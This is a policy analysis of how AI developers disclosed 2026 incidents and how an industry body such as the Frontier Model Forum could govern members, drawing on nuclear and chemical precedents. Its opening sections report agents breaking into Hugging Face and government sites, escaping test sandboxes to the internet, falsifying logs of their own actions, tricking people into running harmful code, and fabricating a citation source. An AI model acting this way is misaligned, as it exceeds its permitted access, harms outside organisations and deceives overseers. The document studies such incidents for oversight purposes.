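OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

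In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Axios concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

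Anthropic started looking through its old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and by the next had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April.

In a third case, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a nearly abandoned German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers published their report on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

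Each delay in the table below runs from the start of the incident to the developer's own public disclosure. The dates in the last row, for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, come partly from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who published first | When the developer disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
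| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring 2026 | Weeks before disclosure, reportedly | Outside researchers, 4 September | 5 September | Months |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | Anthropic | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Late September | Anthropic | 9 October | 83 days |

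In three of these cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew what its models had done. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in one day after making the connection, and Anthropic took six days to disclose its three incidents.

In the wiki case, by contrast, OpenAI officials knew about the activity and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting relayed in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company had also acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties reported them publicly.

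There have been other late disclosures. The Indian Express reported that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. OpenAI revealed the breach of an Australian government website around the time it paused training of its most capable models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Neither article gives the date the developer found out, so these delays could reflect slow detection, slow disclosure or both.

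Outsiders can also find an incident without being able to tell who caused it. On 28 September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. The activity was consistent with what Transluce had seen from OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently link it to the company. An industry host could help by asking every member to search its logs for visits to that website on those two days. It could then share any findings with the Canadian government, if the member concerned agreed.

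### Whether a warning passed through the Forum

Anthropic wrote that it began its review in response to OpenAI's public disclosure, and its account does not mention the Forum. Anthropic may also have received a private warning, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

A private warning about Hugging Face could not have saved much time, because OpenAI made the connection only one day before it told everyone. A warning about the earlier signs might have saved much more. If OpenAI had told other developers about its agents' unauthorised internet access a week after its team saw it in late May, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic would have found its April incident in early June, about seven weeks sooner.

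This warning would not have needed to name OpenAI. "Check whether agents in your sealed tests are reaching the internet" would have been enough for Anthropic to start searching, although the news that a rival's agents had broken into a well-known company probably made the search seem more urgent. The bigger obstacle was inside OpenAI, where the staff who noticed the problem and the leaders who handled the July security incident did not have the same information. A host that hears only from a firm's leaders would have missed the signs too.

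### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, after consulting outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. The same day, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked for that analysis and set many of its terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in detail.

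Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers.

OpenAI set the period the investigators would examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about what the agents did and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) points out that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation process and its planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's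 report before it came out and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the analysis, except a general description of the terms. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts marked in the text.

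METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material. A stronger pressure was probably the concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in future. METR acknowledged that this concern had affected some of its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. An industry host would face the same pressure and would also depend on fees from the firm it was reporting on.

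The analysis still contained findings that OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed. It reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. But the most embarrassing facts about OpenAI's staff, such as the warning signs they had missed, came from OpenAI's own report. The public therefore relies mostly on OpenAI for an account of the company's conduct, although it has an independent account of what the agents did.

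On the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. This is a fair objection to calling the investigation fully independent. However, METR and Redwood agreed terms within about eight days of OpenAI's first disclosure and published four weeks later. OpenAI also invited them back twice to look at more data.

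Anthropic may be offering broader access. When it disclosed its three incidents, it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious ones.

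### OpenAI's disclosure framework

After the wiki episode, OpenAI promised to define which kinds of misbehaviour it would disclose. The EU code of practice it had signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explained.

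OpenAI published the result on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. "Misalignment" here means that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. Any employee can flag a case for publication, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A published report describes what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the problem. OpenAI can publish before it has finished investigating or found a fix, which should shorten the delay.

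OpenAI released six reports along with the framework. In one case from October 2025, a model could not find a source for its answer, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite that. The public learned of it roughly 11 months later. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to combine several cases into one report.

OpenAI also observed that there was "no industry-wide framework with explicit standards" for how developers should disclose misalignment. By then the Forum's agreement had been in place for almost 18 months. The agreement covers private exchange and OpenAI was writing about public disclosure, so the remark does not mean the agreement had failed. But it does show that the industry's existing host had not created such a framework. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers,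 standards bodies and regulators.

The framework would still have let OpenAI keep the wiki episode private if its staff had judged it unimportant. In CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, an analyst at the research firm Omdia called the process a step in the right direction but "internal and voluntary". An industry host could improve on it by collecting every case that employees flag, including those the firm decides not to publish, and reporting how many there were, though OpenAI has not committed to such an arrangement.

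### Whether confidentiality brings earlier reports

Supporters of confidentiality expect firms to report more when outsiders cannot use an admission against them. The US nuclear industry, for example, keeps its own ratings of power plants confidential. Publishing a finding against one AI developer might also make the others more guarded.

The delays in 2026 give this argument only limited support. Slow detection accounts for most of the delay in three of the four cases in the table. Better monitoring would have helped more than a promise of confidentiality, because a firm cannot report something it has not noticed.

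Confidentiality could have mattered most in the wiki episode, because OpenAI knew about the wiki and said nothing publicly. But OpenAI already had a confidential channel in the Forum. If it used the Forum to tell the other members, the channel worked for them while the public learned nothing. If it did not, confidentiality alone was not enough to get a report. The public record is consistent with both, but someone with access to the Forum's records could find out which happened.

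Publicity did produce quick results in July. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face had also complained publicly that safety filters on leading AI models had blocked its staff from analysing the attack, so they had to use a model they ran themselves. OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access to models without those restrictions. A private alert to Forum members might have led to the same fix, but Hugging Face was not part of that channel.

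After critics attacked OpenAI for failing to disclose incidents promptly, it published six more and promised regular reports. It may have concluded that silence was riskier than disclosure because researchers would find the incidents anyway. That reasoning would not apply to an incident that leaves no trace outside the firm, such as an agent that escapes its test environment and does nothing. Confidentiality is therefore most valuable for near misses and internal failures. It is much less valuable for break-ins at other companies, where the victim needs to know what happened.

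### Which publications have precedent

Member-funded hosts such as FS-ISAC have sent out technical alerts for decades. An AI host could send similar alerts about the gaps that let agents reach the internet, provided whoever reported a gap had labelled the report as shareable.

The lessons that FS-ISAC's members share and IT-ISAC's trend analysis also offer some precedent for anonymised lessons, but they are weaker precedents for informing the public because they mainly serve members. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* comes closer to a public version, documenting dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, but METR is not an industry host.

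Incident counts may be the most useful findings a host could publish, because there are now so many incidents. The Free Press Journal, relaying Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by models. Most had caused no known real-world harm. No host could investigate who was at fault in each case, but it could publish yearly totals for each type of misbehaviour. It would have to agree on definitions first, since a firm that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that does not.

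Findings that name a firm at fault have come from sources other than industry bodies. After agents probed its website in October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* and named Trajectory Labs as the company involved. Outside researchers exposed the wiki episode, and OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own failures.

AISI offers a limited example from government. On 4 August it disclosed that an agent in one of its tests had created fake accounts and tried to trick real people into running harmful code. It had already told GitHub, the software platform where this happened, and GitHub suspended the account and helped to notify users. Anthropic published its review of what appears to be the same test, involving its model Mythos 5, 80 days after AISI's disclosure. AISI was able to publish without waiting for the developer,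 but it was mainly reporting on a test it had designed and run itself.

A member-funded host with rules like those of FS-ISAC and IT-ISAC would have less freedom to do this, because it could not name a firm as the source of a report without the firm's consent. The Forum has not published any rule letting its staff name a member without that consent.

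## Whether an industry host can act against a dominant funder

A host that cannot name a member in public may still press it in private, cut off its access to other firms' reports or report it to a regulator. But the firm whose behaviour most needs correcting may also be one whose funding the host depends on.

### Six possible actions

Suppose the host learns that Firm A, whose model broke into an online shop, still isn't reading its test logs. The table lists what the host could do, from mildest to harshest.

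| Action | What the host would do | What Firm A could lose | What the Forum has published about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Tell Firm A's managers that their monitoring is inadequate | Very little | Nothing, though its staff could simply call |
| Demand for correction | Set a deadline for reading the logs, then check | Staff time and some control over its testing | Nothing |
| Suspended access | Stop sending Firm A other members' reports | Warnings about jailbreaks and attackers | Nothing |
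| Public naming | Announce that Firm A has not fixed the problem | Customers, and perhaps a lawsuit | Nothing |
| Expulsion | End Firm A's membership | Its board seat and the reputation of belonging | Nothing |
| Referral to a regulator | Send the evidence to an authority | Whatever the law allows the authority to impose | Nothing specific |

The Frontier Model Forum describes in its annual report how a firm qualifies for membership, but not how a firm could lose it. Most associations have some rule for removing a member, so the Forum's unpublished bylaws may well contain one. It is also unclear whether a firm must keep meeting the safety criterion after it joins. The Forum could perhaps rely on its privacy notice to make a referral, since the notice allows it to disclose personal data to prevent death or serious injury. But a referral would normally need Firm A's technical reports as well.

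Suspension and expulsion are problematic penalties for a safety body because if the host stops telling Firm A about jailbreaks, attackers can keep using them on Firm A's customers. A host that took its purpose seriously would probably keep sending urgent warnings to a suspended member, which would make the punishment much milder.

### What losing a member would cost

If six firms paid equal shares of the Forum's $3 million revenue, losing one would cost it $500,000, or 17%. The real shares are not public. Health-ISAC would lose as large a share of its revenue only if 24 members paying its top rate left at once.

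The Forum could probably survive losing one firm's fee. The other five firms would each have to pay $600,000 instead of $500,000, and companies of their size would hardly notice the difference. The Forum also had about $1 million left over from its first year, enough to replace the lost fee for two years if it has not since spent the money.

The Forum would be in more trouble if firms with financial ties left together. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. If Microsoft left with OpenAI, the Forum would lose a third of its budget, and the remaining four firms would have to pay $750,000 each. If Amazon and Google left with Anthropic, it would lose half, and the remaining three would have to pay $1 million each. They could still afford it, but they might not want to pay twice as much when only half the members remained to share information.

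A departing member's information is harder to replace than its money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the six members send the host 120 reports a year, and that Firm A, which runs the most agents, sends 48 of them. If Firm A leaves, the host loses 17% of its money and 40% of its reports. Automated Indicator Sharing had a similar loss in 2022, when its volume collapsed, mostly because one agency left.

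Firm A would also lose less than the others. It receives 72 reports a year from the other five members, while each of them receives about 106, including 48 from Firm A. The member that contributes the most reports therefore has the strongest bargaining position, even if everyone pays the same fee.

The host also needs its members' staff. The Frontier Model Forum says it draws on its member firms' technical and operational expertise, and it spent only $402,000 on its own staff in its first year. That would not pay for many people who can test a jailbreak on a frontier model. If Firm A withdrew its engineers, the host might struggle to check the reports it still received.

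New members must fund the Forum for at least three years, which should discourage them from leaving during a dispute. But if the same term applied to the four founders, who started the Forum in July 2023, it ended around the time of the Hugging Face break-in. The Forum has not disclosed whether they renewed it.

### Who would be left to vote

A fair board would ask the accused firm's director to stand aside, along with directors from any firm that has invested in it or received investment from it. The next table applies this rule to the Forum's six seats, counting only the three investments above.

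| Firm accused | Directors who stand aside | Directors who can vote |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI, Microsoft | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, Amazon, Google | Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Amazon | Amazon, Anthropic | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Google | Google, Anthropic | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
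| Meta | Meta | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Only three directors could vote in a case against Anthropic. If the bylaws required votes from a majority of the six seats, the board could not act, because it would need four votes. Further investment in Anthropic by other members would reduce the number of eligible directors. If Microsoft also held shares, for example, only Meta and OpenAI could vote.

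Standing aside is also only a partial solution, because the accused firm's rivals would still vote after its allies withdrew. Three of the four votes in a case against OpenAI would belong to Anthropic and its two investors, who might gain customers if OpenAI looked unsafe. Two of the three votes in a case against Anthropic would belong to OpenAI and its investor. Meta, the only member outside both groups, also makes competing models.

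### What antitrust law allows

Rivals who vote to punish a competitor risk a lawsuit. The most relevant precedent is again *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, a U.S. Supreme Court case involving a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers. Pacific Stationery, a member since 1958, also ran a wholesale business. In 1978 the members voted to expel it without notice, a hearing or any explanation. Pacific argued that they were retaliating against its wholesale business. The cooperative argued that Pacific had broken the bylaws by not reporting a change of ownership.

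A court judges an expulsion by the "rule of reason", looking at how the expulsion actually affected competition, unless such a group has market power or controls something that competitors need. The Court accepted that cooperatives must be able to enforce reasonable rules. It also held that the lack of a hearing could not decide the antitrust question either way.

This gives the Forum some room to discipline a member, but less than the stationers had, because a court would be more likely to find that the Forum's members have market power. The Court also noted that if a cooperative's stated reason for an expulsion had little to do with its legitimate purposes, it might be appropriate to infer anticompetitive intent. Suppose the Forum expelled OpenAI for disclosing an incident late but kept Anthropic, which took 83 days to disclose the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The Forum could answer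 that Anthropic had not known about the tip for most of that time, but OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that lateness was not the real reason for the expulsion.

The mildest actions, such as a private warning, carry much less risk because they don't stop anyone from competing. The greatest risk would come from Amazon, Google and Microsoft jointly refusing to rent computing power to a firm. They supply much of the computing power that AI developers use, so together they could do far more damage to a firm this way than by expelling it from the Forum. Boycotts that cut a competitor off from a necessary supply are the kind that the Court has most often condemned without a detailed inquiry.

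An industry body has more freedom when Congress has given it the job of policing its members. The Supreme Court held in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that securities law gave the exchange some protection from antitrust claims, but only when it used fair procedures. No comparable law gives the Forum a disciplinary role. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would also lack this protection if it opened without a legal mandate.

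### How the nuclear industry's host dealt with Peach Bottom

The best example of an industry body confronting a member comes from nuclear power. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO inspects its members' plants, rates them and reports the results confidentially to their managers. In the 1980s it repeatedly found serious problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company.

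INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a confidential letter to the utility's board on 11 January 1988. The utility's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO found declining performance and told the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating |
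| June 1986 | The NRC criticised the plant's management in its own assessment |
| October 1986 | INPO raised the rating to 4 after some improvement |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on shift |
| August 1987 | INPO briefed a committee of the utility's board |
| September 1987 | INPO rated the plant 5 again |
| 11 January 1988 | Pate wrote to the board |

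INPO looked for failures itself instead of depending on the utility to report them. Its inspectors, with colleagues borrowed from other utilities, watched the plant's staff at work and recorded what they saw against a list of standards. They presented their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. When a plant did badly, INPO scheduled the next inspection early and sent a small team to check on progress before then.

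INPO also insisted on seeing evidence that the company wanted to keep private. In December 1987 Pate asked for the company's internal investigation of the sleeping operators. The company had just refused a similar request, and its chief operating officer resisted again. Pate told him that INPO, as a safety organisation, had an "inherent right to know the relevant facts", and the company gave way. INPO found about seven inches of interview records. According to one or more witnesses, everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights there.

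Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He blamed senior managers more than the operators, and complained that the utility had held no one in its corporate organisation accountable. He asked the utility to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's leaders, and to give every board member a copy.

The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, mattered because it already had a right to INPO's findings. As a condition of cover, it required the utility to let INPO send it every evaluation. The utility agreed in November 1984, a month before the first of these bad reports. The insurer could therefore have raised the premium or refused cover, although Pate's letter does not indicate that it did either.

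In his covering letter of 29 January, Austin told the NRC that INPO had raised "no new substantive issues" and that senior management accepted full responsibility. According to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, he resigned five days later. A questioner told the NRC that year that INPO's report was highly critical of the utility's plan for restarting the plant. The NRC turned down a request for broader public hearings on Peach Bottom, citing INPO's report as one reason they were unnecessary.

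This intervention was impressive but late. INPO had been warning the utility for more than two years when the NRC shut the plant, and it wrote to the full board more than nine months after the shutdown. The sleeping operators were exposed by General Electric engineers, not INPO's inspectors. The utility had hired the engineers to make its operators more professional, and they went to the NRC after complaining to the utility without success. Stello (1988) told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the NRC had confirmed the information before issuing its order.

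INPO's influence at Peach Bottom cannot be separated from that of the regulator, the NRC. The plant could not restart without the NRC's approval, so the utility, Philadelphia Electric, had a strong reason to satisfy its critics. The NRC wrote that the company produced a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding" by the regulator and other outside organisations. Philadelphia Electric was also one of many utilities in INPO, so Pate could confront it without risking INPO's survival. The case shows that a member-funded body can seek changes in a member company's leadership, but it does not show that such a body can do this to a dominant funder.

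### What happened in the chemical industry without sanctions

American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989, when public opinion of the industry was falling after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the program's codes, which included more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much a firm had to reduce its pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the main study the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

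*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that plants had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

King and Lenox first weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they were. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and the type of chemical it made, and compared the prediction with what the plant released:

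Relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A positive score meant that a plant was dirtier than similar plants that year. The study standardised the scores, averaged them by firm, and measured how much each firm's average fell from one year to the next.

Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and then improved more slowly. Their scores fell by 0.045 less per year than non-members' scores, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. Total emissions followed a similar pattern. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2.

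These results are stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it made members worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. The data could not show whether members had improved in other ways, such as preparing for emergencies.

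Later studies disagree about whether the programme worked, depending on what they measured. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents, by 2.99 per 100 plants each year, or 69.3%, under its main method. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

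One possible explanation is that accidents are more visible to the public than routine emissions. Journalists cover an explosion at a member's site, while a slow leak is recorded as a number in a government database. If AI developers responded in the same way, a host without sanctions might help prevent highly visible break-ins but do little about less visible failures.

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to have outside auditors certify them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit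 could have gone unnoticed. Still, the two null results are a reason not to assume that audits alone will change behaviour.

The programme continues under the association's new name. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It does not compare members with non-members, so the reduction could have had causes other than the programme.

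Responsible Care may have helped its members by protecting their reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other companies after the programme began. That would give firms a good reason to keep paying for it even if their emissions did not improve. An AI host could likewise protect its members' reputations without making their models much safer, and its managers would find it hard to tell from membership renewals whether safety had improved.

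### Whether frontier AI has the conditions that helped INPO

To explain why the two programmes turned out differently, King and Lenox drew on research by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful. INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, regulation limited competition among INPO's members, and the NRC could punish a utility that ignored INPO. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later added that effective programmes need impartial checks and a way to revise their rules. Two programmes are too few to prove which of these conditions mattered most, but the list is useful for comparison with the Forum.

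| Condition | INPO in the 1980s | Responsible Care in the 1990s | The Forum in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host checks members itself | Yes, through inspections | No, members assessed themselves | No inspections publicly known |
| Findings reach people with power over managers | Yes, a board and an insurer | Little sign of it | No such arrangement published |
| Members compete only weakly | Largely | No | No |
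| The host could lose a member without serious harm | Probably | Probably, with about 180 members | It could replace the money but not the information |
| An outside authority can force a change | Yes, the NRC | Regulators did not enforce the codes | Only in part |

Small size is the Forum's one clear similarity to INPO. Six firms can watch each other more easily than 180 can, but each is also harder to replace. A bigger difference is that the Forum's members compete for customers. A utility in Ohio could not take Philadelphia Electric's customers, so it had little to gain from weakening the company and much to lose from another accident. OpenAI's customers can switch to Anthropic in an afternoon, so Anthropic could gain from weakening OpenAI.

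The Forum could copy some of INPO's methods without a new law. Its director could write to the board of a member that ignored repeated warnings, as Pate did. Members could also agree to let the host inspect their monitoring. The insurer's role seems harder to fill, because no AI insurer is publicly known to require a developer to hand over an industry body's assessments.

Outside checks on AI companies are growing but still weak in the United States. California's and New York's laws concern reporting incidents, not shutting systems down. The White House accord is voluntary. OpenAI itself chose to pause training of its most capable models in 2026, and it can choose when to resume.

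The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model and require it to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission could not use these powers until August 2026, so there is little evidence of how readily it will. The powers also do not depend on the Forum's findings, and the Forum has announced no arrangement for sending those findings to the Commission. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, the regulator had INPO's criticisms while the utility was seeking permission to restart.

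## Governance designs that reduce dependence on members

The Forum can change how its members pay, who sits on its board and what its staff may publish, but it cannot create a regulator to back it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems on seven points, including who submits and receives reports, how enforcement works and whether reporters stay anonymous. Funding is not among them, although it affects most of the seven when members fund the host.

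### Dues paid in advance and a cap on each firm's share

If members pay several years' dues at once, a firm that quits during a dispute forfeits the dues it paid for the remaining years. Suppose each of the Forum's six members paid $1.5 million in advance to cover three years. A firm that left after the first year would forfeit $1 million, and the host could keep to its budget for two more years. The host's managers would then have less reason to treat that firm leniently.

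This protection weakens as the next payment approaches, because a firm can threaten not to renew. Staggering the terms would mean that only two of the six firms were up for renewal at a time. But a firm could still stop sending reports after it had paid.

The main drawback of paying a host several years in advance is that members lose an easy way to punish poor work. An ISAC whose members can leave every year has to keep its alerts useful. The Forum comes closest to this design with its three-year funding commitment, but a promise to pay is less secure than money already paid, because the Forum might have to sue a firm whose information it needs. IT-ISAC and Health-ISAC keep the dues of members that leave early, which protects them for a year at most.

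The host could cap the share of its budget that any one firm provides. Under a 10% cap, the Forum's six members could pay at most $1.8 million of a $3 million budget. The other $1.2 million could come from 24 smaller developers, hosting sites and heavy users of AI paying $50,000 each. The cap would help the host resist its largest funders and include non-members. However, the host would have to vet 24 more organisations, any of which might leak a report, although it could send them only edited alerts.

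A cap on each member's share of funding would have to treat firms with financial ties as one funder. Otherwise Anthropic, Amazon and Google could each pay 10% and together control 30% of the money. Health-ISAC has no known cap, but its size has the same effect, since its highest fee is about 0.7% of its revenue.

### Independent directors and recusal

Independent directors, who work for no member and have no product to protect, could help with all three tests. A researcher on the board might argue for accepting outsiders' reports, and independent directors could more easily approve a finding that embarrassed a member or vote to suspend that member.

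Independent directors would also fix the main weakness of recusal, which leaves an accused firm's rivals to judge it. If the Forum added seven independent directors, they would outnumber the three current directors who could vote in a case against Anthropic.

If member firms choose the independent directors and can decline to reappoint them, those directors have a reason to please the firms. Long single terms would reduce this pressure, and so would letting the independent directors choose their own successors. The host would have to pay these directors and show them confidential reports, and members might share less with a board they no longer controlled.

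The by-laws of FINRA, the brokerage regulator on which three AI developers are modelling their new body, require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside it. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, so they cannot leave when they dislike a decision. But AI developers can leave the Forum, so it might receive fewer reports if most of its directors were independent.

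Recusal is much easier to set up, because it needs only a written rule. The rule should cover investments between members and require a majority of only the directors who remain, so that the board can still act when several stand aside. FS-ISAC has a conflict-of-interest policy, but its tax return does not show whether the policy has ever kept a large member's director out of a vote.

### Staff alerts and publication after a fixed delay

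A board that meets every few months cannot approve an urgent warning in time. FS-ISAC lets its staff send alerts without asking the board, but they must follow the sender's Traffic Light Protocol label, which limits who can see the information. For an AI host, the label would probably be a bigger obstacle than the board, because a developer could mark every embarrassing report RED, which bars recipients from sharing it further.

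The host could ask members to agree in advance that staff may turn any report, whatever its label, into a short warning. In the cipher case, the warning might read "Test whether your filters catch enciphered questions about chemistry." It would leave out the working prompt and Firm A's name. The agreement would help the host warn non-members and publish technical alerts that a member would rather delay.

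A careless warning could help an attacker or reveal which firm had the problem, and members might report less after one such mistake. The power to issue warnings would also mean little if the board could fire the host's chief for using it. A rule that only the independent directors could dismiss the chief would make the chief more confident in using that power.

Publishing after a fixed delay further reduces the host's dependence on members. The host would tell Firm A that it planned to publish an account of the incident in, say, 90 days, and Firm A would have to give a good reason for any extension. Without this rule, staff have to ask permission, and Firm A can stop publication by not answering.

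Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in many companies' software, has for years given software makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker misses the deadline, the team generally publishes the details. This works partly because Project Zero finds the flaws itself and does not need the maker's permission to publish. A member-funded host would mostly publish what members had volunteered, so a firm could avoid a similar deadline by not reporting the incident.

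The rule would therefore work best for reports from victims and researchers, which Firm A cannot withhold. The host would need a different rule for jailbreaks that nobody can fully fix. It could publish the general lesson on time and keep the working prompt secret.

### The electricity sector's compulsory levy

A levy required by law prevents firms from withdrawing their funding. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) is the clearest American example of a body funded this way. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid, runs the centre.

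Congress made this funding possible in 2005, when it authorised the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to approve the budget of a national reliability organisation. NERC divides its costs among the companies that supply electricity, mostly in proportion to how much their customers use. The companies generally recover the money through customers' bills. E-ISAC's core costs are part of this budget, although utilities that join its network-monitoring programme pay extra.

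E-ISAC is funded by a compulsory levy, so a utility cannot cut its contribution because it dislikes a warning, or save money by leaving others to pay. Small utilities can take part without paying separate membership dues, which helps include organisations that might otherwise stay out. The levy does much less to make information public, because E-ISAC still shares most of its information confidentially within the sector.

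NERC can penalise a utility for breaking its standards, so a utility might hesitate to describe a security failure to the same organisation. NERC therefore separates its enforcement staff from E-ISAC's staff, who may not pass on what utilities tell them. Utilities have to trust that this separation holds, since both groups work for NERC.

Some of the reporting by utilities is also mandatory. One NERC cybersecurity standard requires them to notify E-ISAC and CISA of serious attacks within an hour of identifying them, and of certain failed attempts by the end of the next day. The requirement to report failed attempts resembles the mandatory near-miss reporting that GovAI wants for AI. It also addresses a weakness of levies, which cannot by themselves make a firm share information.

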